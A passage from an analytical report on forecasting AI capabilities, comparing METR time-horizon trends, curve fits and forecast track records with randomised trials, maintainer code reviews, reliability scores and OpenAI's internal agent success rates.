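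Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither METR's formula nor theirs uses release dates to estimate horizons, so neither builds the trend in. They plotted the AI systems' abilities, the *α* values, after rescaling them to fit METR's scale. The resulting chart was almost identical to METR's, and closer to it than a chart of their own improved horizons was. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of task length in hours. Someone comparing the overall pace of progress can still use it, but shouldn't treat the increase from 4 minutes to 15 as equal to later increases by the same multiple.

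The same problem could return for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks cover. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement will look huge. A real improvement would look small if difficulty rose steeply over that range instead. Checking the fit on tasks shorter than 30 hours can't show which will happen.

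Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, whatever the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, where human time had little to do with whether AI succeeded. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of economically useful tasks. "AI can do four-hour tasks" makes sense for METR's software tasks, but it may have no clear meaning for office work in general.

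### Work that needs judgment

METR has always acknowledged that its tasks are simpler than real work. Witkin quotes several differences listed in METR's original paper: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Longer tasks of the same kind would have the same limitations.

METR has therefore started testing models on work that calls for judgment. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release in September 2026, with ten business days of access. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has a clear numerical score. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review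 and edit before METR approved the final text.

The November update includes results on this kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Apparently a design can pass that bar without being useful to METR. The ratings come from METR's researchers, who know what they need from an evaluation, but outsiders can't easily repeat the ratings.

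Training may partly explain the contrast with software tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is much harder to use when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones, though people disagree about why.

Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. A person has to assess every attempt, which limits the number of runs, and skilled people may disagree about the result. The ratings also have no natural unit. A move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in one year shows improvement, but METR can't convert it into hours or a doubling time.

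## How trend forecasts have turned out

METR has estimated a doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, though not for work that needs judgment, and anyone can extrapolate from it. Some forecasts based on this trend can now be checked, as can older forecasts of benchmark scores, and most of them were too low.

### From one hour to a work week

Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. On METR's January 2026 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over 18 months later, in early September 2026. By extrapolation, the best horizon should have reached about 6 hours by then with a seven-month doubling time, or about 24 hours with a four-month one. Both rates were in print by July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*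 (2025) gave seven months as the doubling time since 2019 and said that it had possibly shortened to four months in 2024.

Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. On that assumption, the seven-month projection was too low by 2.7 doublings and the four-month projection by 0.7. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate than either, too low by 5.3 doublings.

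The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can move a horizon considerably. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, or about 0.6 doublings. A shift of that size could account for most of the four-month projection's error, but it is too small to explain the seven-month projection's error. Noise in the starting value could also account for most of the four-month projection's error. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the four-month projection of 24 hours could be anywhere from 13 to 42 hours.

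### Dated forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% only by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. On the logistic scale that Epoch's index uses, the gain was about four times what they expected. The forecasters had to rely mostly on judgment because MATH was only a few months old and had no series of past scores to extrapolate.

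The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also collected judgments in a 2022 tournament. Participants could consult trends, but they gave their own probabilities and debated them with each other. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. One outcome doesn't prove that either probability was wrong, but the experts' estimate was nearly four times as high as the superforecasters'.

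Surveys about more distant milestones also rest on judgment, and nobody can score them yet, but their results have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. A year of news can't normally justify a 48-year change, so at least one of those two dates was probably little more than a guess.

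On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast of the longest measured time horizon at the end of the year. The longest was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought the pace might have picked up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

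Cotra abandoned that forecast seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, given its wide interval, so she also looked at the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

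Astra's time horizon of one work week in September had already reached her original 80th percentile, with almost four months left in the year. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 84 hours at the end of December, far above her first median and somewhat below her second. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her January percentiles implied only about a 2% chance of a result that high. She had used her judgment to adjust the trend upward, but by far too little.

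A forecast can also fail when it relies almost entirely on a trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of how long a task models can do without a chain of thought, that is, without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same team had predicted a horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its estimate for Astra, released a few months later, is in line with the 30 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute found on mathematics alone. The estimate is rough, because the tests include few long tasks and Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests. But even if it were four times too high, Astra would already have reached the horizon predicted for 2028.

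These cases can't show how often forecasts are too low. People are more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly than one that was roughly right. Most of the recent misses also cover the same two years of unusually fast progress, so they are closer to one error than to several independent ones.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has been harder to grade because it makes predictions about many quantities. It combined the trend in time horizons with judgment about how much AI would speed up AI research. Early in 2026, the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about two thirds as fast as the scenario had predicted.

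By November the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought its original date looked right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, "will be happening in 2027 after all". He changed his mind because METR had reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi puts that speedup several months ahead of the scenario, though the comparison is loose because METR's estimate is so uncertain.

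The scenario has predicted faster growth in task length than has occurred. Naam describes a chart from the project's original forecast, on a scale like METR's, that has AI completing tasks of several months by November 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's figure of a work week is well short of that. A reader could therefore judge the scenario too slow on the acceleration of research and too fast on task length. A scenario is also one path that its authors thought plausible, so missing one date counts against it less than missing a stated median would. The project has since revised its forecasts.

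Naam's main complaint is that these forecasts overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times as long as those at Google. He puts the *AI 2027* figure at more than 100 times too long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did.

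The trend has held up better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are improving faster on long tasks that they sometimes complete than on short ones that they should complete every time. A forecast that extends a benchmark trend to real work has to specify the success rate, and *AI 2027* appears to have been far too optimistic about high success rates.

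### Choosing where the trend starts

METR's January revision gives three doubling times, depending on the first year of data included. The table starts from METR's estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and projects growth at each rate to Astra's release 283 days later.

| Models included | Doubling time | Projected horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
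| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

The third row is closest to the reported work week. Extended to the end of 2026, it gives about 120 hours. A forecaster who used the shortest window in January would therefore have come close to Cotra's revised guess without waiting for Opus 4.6.

The projection depends on the choice of window more than the statistical uncertainty in the slope shows. For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which implies a time horizon of 18 to 33 hours in September. That whole range falls between the projections from the other two windows. Such an interval reflects how well a line fits the chosen models and doesn't account for the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong ones.

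A short window contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the trend. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days and Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. With those figures, the same projection gives 29 hours instead of 48. The doubling time since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131, because the revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for the newest models. Long tasks determine the newest estimates, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

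The window since 2024 gave the most accurate forecast in this case because the pace changed around then and didn't change back. If the fast period had been a run of good luck, the long window would have been more accurate. Forecasters therefore need a reason for their choice of window that is independent of the forecast it produces. In January 2026 they had a fairly good reason to choose the recent window, since the first reasoning models had come out in September 2024. Epoch's acceleration test later showed that giving those models their own trend line improved predictions. But someone forecasting in mid-2024 would have had only the slower trend.

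### A sigmoid through the same points

Every window in the table assumes exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a slowdown about as well. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

*h* = *γ* · σ(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

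Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, σ is again the logistic curve, and *γ* is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The curve's growth speeds up until the inflection point and slows down after it. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, those are typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

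The comparison favours the sigmoid because of how the curves were fitted, which has little to do with AI. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes is 16 minutes, but a tenfold overestimate for a model that can only do two-second tasks is 18 seconds. When errors are measured in minutes, the result therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of recent models, and a curve fitted to those models will match them better than one fitted to the percentage growth of all 15. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

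Later measurements can test the ceiling that the sigmoid predicts. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this case is 6 June 2025. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The value on 6 June should lie between them, which implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 4½ hours. On METR's revised tasks, the same reasoning gives 4 to 7 hours.

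Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. That result alone didn't rule out the preprint's curve, because its interval reached down to 5 hours. The later horizons of 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May and a work week in November did rule it out, unless the new tasks inflate horizons several times over. METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, was also too low, by the 2.7 doublings calculated earlier. An exponential with a shorter doubling time still fits the data, but a forecaster who shortens it after seeing the results has made a new fit, which needs its own test.

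#### Successive technologies

The more interesting part of the paper is a model in which progress comes from several technologies that each level off. Its version for language models has two, the base model and reasoning:

*h* = *γ*₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*(*d*))

The base part, *b*, and the reasoning part, *r*, are both sigmoid functions of a model's release date, and *r* is zero for a model that doesn't reason. The two multiply because reasoning adds more to a better base model. Fitting them to METR's data put the inflection point of *b* in November 2024 and that of *r* on 6 June 2026. The second date was an extrapolation, since it fell more than six months after the release of the last model in the data.

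Ge and colleagues also prove what happens with *k* technologies whose inflection points come at regular intervals of *α*. At time *x*, between the first and the last inflection, the product is roughly

exp(−(*α*/2) · (*k* − *x*/*α*)²)

The growth rate, which is the slope of the exponent, is *k* − *x*/*α*. It starts near *k* and falls by one each time a technology passes its inflection, until progress stops after the last one. Suppose two technologies would each double the horizon every eight months on their own. Together they double it every four months. When the first levels off, the doubling time returns to eight months, and when the second levels off, growth stops.

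In this simplified version, all the technologies are present from the beginning, so growth can only slow down. METR instead measured faster doubling since 2024 than before. The version with two technologies can produce a speed-up because reasoning arrives late, and a third technology could produce another. That makes the idea hard to refute, since its supporters can explain any continued growth by adding a technology. The forecast with two technologies was easier to check. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Astra's reported horizon two months later was far above both curves.

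Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, say that their multiplicative assumption needs much more validation, and describe their aim as showing how fragile existing forecasts are. The failure of their curve doesn't refute their point about fragility, since METR's preferred curve also went wrong, in the opposite direction from the one they had warned about.

#### Why the data can't settle it

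METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The logistic curve σ(*x*) = *e*ˣ / (1 + *e*ˣ) is below the exponential *e*ˣ by a proportion of exactly σ(*x*). A horizon that has reached 10% of its ceiling is therefore 10% below the exponential it started on, and one that has reached half its ceiling is 50% below, or one doubling behind. The uncertainty in a single recent model's horizon is larger than that, so if the ceiling were 80 hours, measuring one model at 40 hours couldn't show that growth was slowing. Showing it would take several models in a row below the exponential, and by then much of the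 slowdown would have happened.

### Reasons for a trend to continue

A curve alone gives forecasters no reason to expect a trend to continue, so they have to look for one in what produces the trend. The most predictable input is compute, the processing power used to build and run AI. Sarma and colleagues think compute has real predictive value because it depends on the economics of hardware and on investors who risk their own money. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress would slow by almost half if training compute stopped growing.

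An input can grow faster than the total it is part of only temporarily. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can raise that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. A trend measured while the share is rising will therefore overstate later growth, however well it fits the data.

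People disagree about which inputs caused the recent acceleration. METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI doing research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If spending caused the acceleration, it should fade when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly, whereas if AI caused it, better models should speed up the work on their successors.

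In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this second possibility into steps. More capable models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The loop only accelerates by itself if no step is too weak. Some economists expected a shortage of compute for experiments to block the middle step. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strong form of that view, under which the block should already have appeared. A shortage could still limit progress later, and some algorithms may only prove useful in larger training runs, which extra labour can't replace. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

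His argument depends on METR being right that AI labour caused most of the acceleration, which METR itself regards as uncertain.

The meaning of a time horizon can also change as the horizon grows. Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Splitting the steps of fixing one bug among several people wouldn't help, but a team can divide a month's work. If most long projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that reliably manage 80 hours could keep making progress on projects of any size, and their horizon would rise far above the trend. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that people could do each part without understanding the whole might take two months by itself. Agents would then need a horizon of months before they could work this way.

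Because of breaks like this, a forecast's accuracy over one or two years is weak evidence of its accuracy over the next five. Reasoning models steepened the trend in 2024, and nobody could have predicted the date from earlier scores. Ge and colleagues make the same point about breaks in general. Extending the exponential assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the ones that level off. That assumption has held for a decade, but the evidence for it comes from the history of research rather than from how well the line fits past data.

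### No matched comparison

There is no known matched comparison of forecasts based on demonstrations and forecasts based on trends. Such a comparison would need forecasts of both kinds, made at the same time about the same question, and a fixed rule for deciding which was closer.

The cases in this report don't show whether demonstrations or measured trends are better evidence for forecasting. After the 1954 translation demonstration, Dostert predicted a working technology in three to five years. Cotra predicted a measurement less than a year ahead, on a scale that already existed. Her forecast was much easier, so its smaller error can't settle the comparison. She also used both kinds of evidence. When she revised her forecast, she cited the browser and C compiler demonstrations alongside METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and the revision moved her forecast in the right direction.

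A proper test would be simple to set up. An organiser could write questions about scores and products a year or two ahead, show some forecasters only recent demonstrations and others only past measurements, and then compare their errors. If the trend group's forecasts were closer on 70% of the questions, about 47 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Those questions would have to be independent, which is difficult because one unexpectedly good model can determine the answers to a dozen of them.

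## Experiments and records from real work

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how much AI helps people at work. Measuring that help requires experiments with people doing real tasks, or records of what happened when people used AI.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is an effect of the AI. That makes a trial better evidence of cause than any benchmark, but its result applies to one set of models, users and tasks at one date. One trial, like a single demonstration, therefore can't show a trend.

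### Two trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment METR ran in the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks. The tasks took two hours on average and came from large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

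The programmers' average time was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The design is stronger because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip. Other field studies count lines of code or code changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three. Laboratory experiments have found large time savings, such as 56% for writing a basic web server, but that job is small, self-contained and similar to much of what models see in training. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study were working on projects they already knew well, which had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The result therefore shows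 only that AI could slow down experts in that setting.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, but it went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR writes time saved as a negative number, which may explain the mistake.

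If the two estimates for the original group were independent, the time needed with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31% between the trials, with an interval from 5% to 50%. That would be good evidence of improvement if the trials were comparable, but METR considers its new data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

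A trial can understate AI's benefit if participants hold back the tasks AI would speed up most. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to half an hour each but not affect the rest, saving her 30% of her time. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving drops to 11%.

METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound for these programmers, and that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and people could matter, and arrives at a speedup of about 20% using values chosen to lean high. This suggests that selection could hide a useful speedup but not a revolutionary one, though no reanalysis can recover data on people who never signed up.

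### Novices in a biology laboratory

The second kind of work is physical. AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which raised concern that they could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the procedure for producing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

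Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, 69% against 55% in growing cells, just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

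Experts and superforecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The 27% was clearly too high, because four successes in 77 give an exact 95% interval that ends at about 13%. But the forecasters also expected AI to make completion 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio falls within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues put its chance of detecting one at 36%.

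Partial progress is more informative here. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI helped people get started and get further. But both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, and over the eight weeks belief in AI's usefulness fell among those who had it and rose among those who didn't. Some of the shortfall may come from users rather than models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

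The trial is evidence against using written tests to estimate what novices can do in a laboratory. But it is poor evidence about the risk from models of late 2026, because its newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, was available only for the last few days of the trial, and people may have become better at using AI since then.

### Code that passes the tests

A cheaper way to connect benchmarks to real work is to have a stricter judge review the same answers. Even if a bug fix passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a project's maintainers would still have to agree to merge it. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

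Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. Even after this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

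The correction is uncertain. With 47 fixes, the exact 95% interval around 68% runs from about 53% to 81%, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% could be corrected to anything from 42% to 64%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. It can't explain the whole gap, which is too large and appeared in all three projects.

Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a much wider interval. In one of the projects, acceptance rose faster than the automated scores. The study therefore gives strong evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how often models produced usable code, but only weak evidence that they overstated the rate of progress.

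A yes-or-no decision can also miss improvement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but the main fault in many fixes shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after the maintainer's comments.

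### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Part | What they measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same |
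| Robustness | Faults, changes of environment, rewording | Accuracy holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent rarely breaks a rule, and does little damage when it does |

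The outcome score, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, and one that succeeds on four scores 0.36. The Brier score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The overall figure averages the first three parts. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide a rare disaster.

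Researchers tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. As agents, the models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably but consistency didn't, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

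Part of the slow rise comes from how the scores work. An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect outcome score because its results are always the same. If it improves until it succeeds half the time on each task, its score falls from 1 to 0, although any user would prefer the improved agent. Most models were also near the maximum on two of the three robustness scores, which left little room to improve. This scoring keeps reliability separate from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but it makes the trend a poor measure of how much more often users get what they want.

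This also explains how their finding fits with METR's 80% time horizon, which has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. Newer models succeed much more often on tasks of a given length, but the outcome is still hard to predict on tasks they only sometimes manage. The higher success rate matters more to a programmer who checks every result, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should worry about the unpredictability. Two benchmarks, with one harness each, are too few to show how general either pattern is.

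### What OpenAI's agents do all day

The most detailed records from use come from OpenAI's own staff. The company published them in September 2026 and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), again on 18 November. The September report covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose, but OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

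The November report, which gave the 46% and 35% success rates cited earlier, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and evaluate models.

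With differences this large, the overall rate can change while the models stay the same. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving code, in a ratio of one to four, the overall success rate would be 36%. At a ratio of three to two, the same agents would succeed 57% of the time. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The overall rate could also understate progress, because people tend to give better agents harder work, and OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for changes in the mix of tasks.

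People may also have changed how closely they supervise the agents. By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running sixteen or more. Someone with sixteen agents can use some of them to try ideas that will probably fail, and has less time to write clear instructions for each. Both could lower the model's success rate without the model getting worse.

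OpenAI's September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well be harder than the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how its classifier scored a session, whereas Waymo has to file its crash reports with a regulator.

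In a survey of 101 of the company's researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or in a separate question 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These answers show that the researchers value the agents but are weak evidence of the actual speedup, because the programmers in Becker and colleagues' study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

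### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* bases its criticism of benchmark charts on these records and similar ones from Google. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps described earlier therefore correspond to benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours, respectively.

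The two time measures differ, however, because an expert may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR times. If the difference were the full tenfold, the remaining gaps would be about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. Ten is the top of the range, so the true gaps are probably larger. Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon is not equivalent to nine hours of a researcher's work.

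His claim that real-world progress is much slower than the charts show is harder to establish. OpenAI's two success rates for each month are enough to fit METR's curve if each of the two ranges is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Fitted horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

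The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months, while the horizon at 80% barely changes. The same four numbers are therefore consistent with both Naam's pessimism and a forecaster's optimism.

The 80% row is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the fitted 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes. The 50% horizon would rise by only 11 minutes. Naam's estimate of the level may be better than this one, since OpenAI also published results for other task lengths, but the change in what researchers delegate affects every version of the calculation. The rise in success on tasks of two to eight hours is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

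In METR's work on judgment, its researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which supports Naam's broader point. But according to thezvi, METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the speed-up there to AI, which is evidence against that point. The effect is much less visible at OpenAI. Agent running time per researcher grew elevenfold from May to October, yet the company's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's own index. The periods differ, and research done in October may not affect a model for months. Even so, an elevenfold increase in agent work is no reason to expect a similar increase in progress.

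### More code, fewer releases

Outside AI companies, too, the work people start with AI has grown faster than the work they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One possible explanation is that writing code is a minority of the work. If coding takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by 30%. The real share is unknown, and more activity isn't the same as faster work, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

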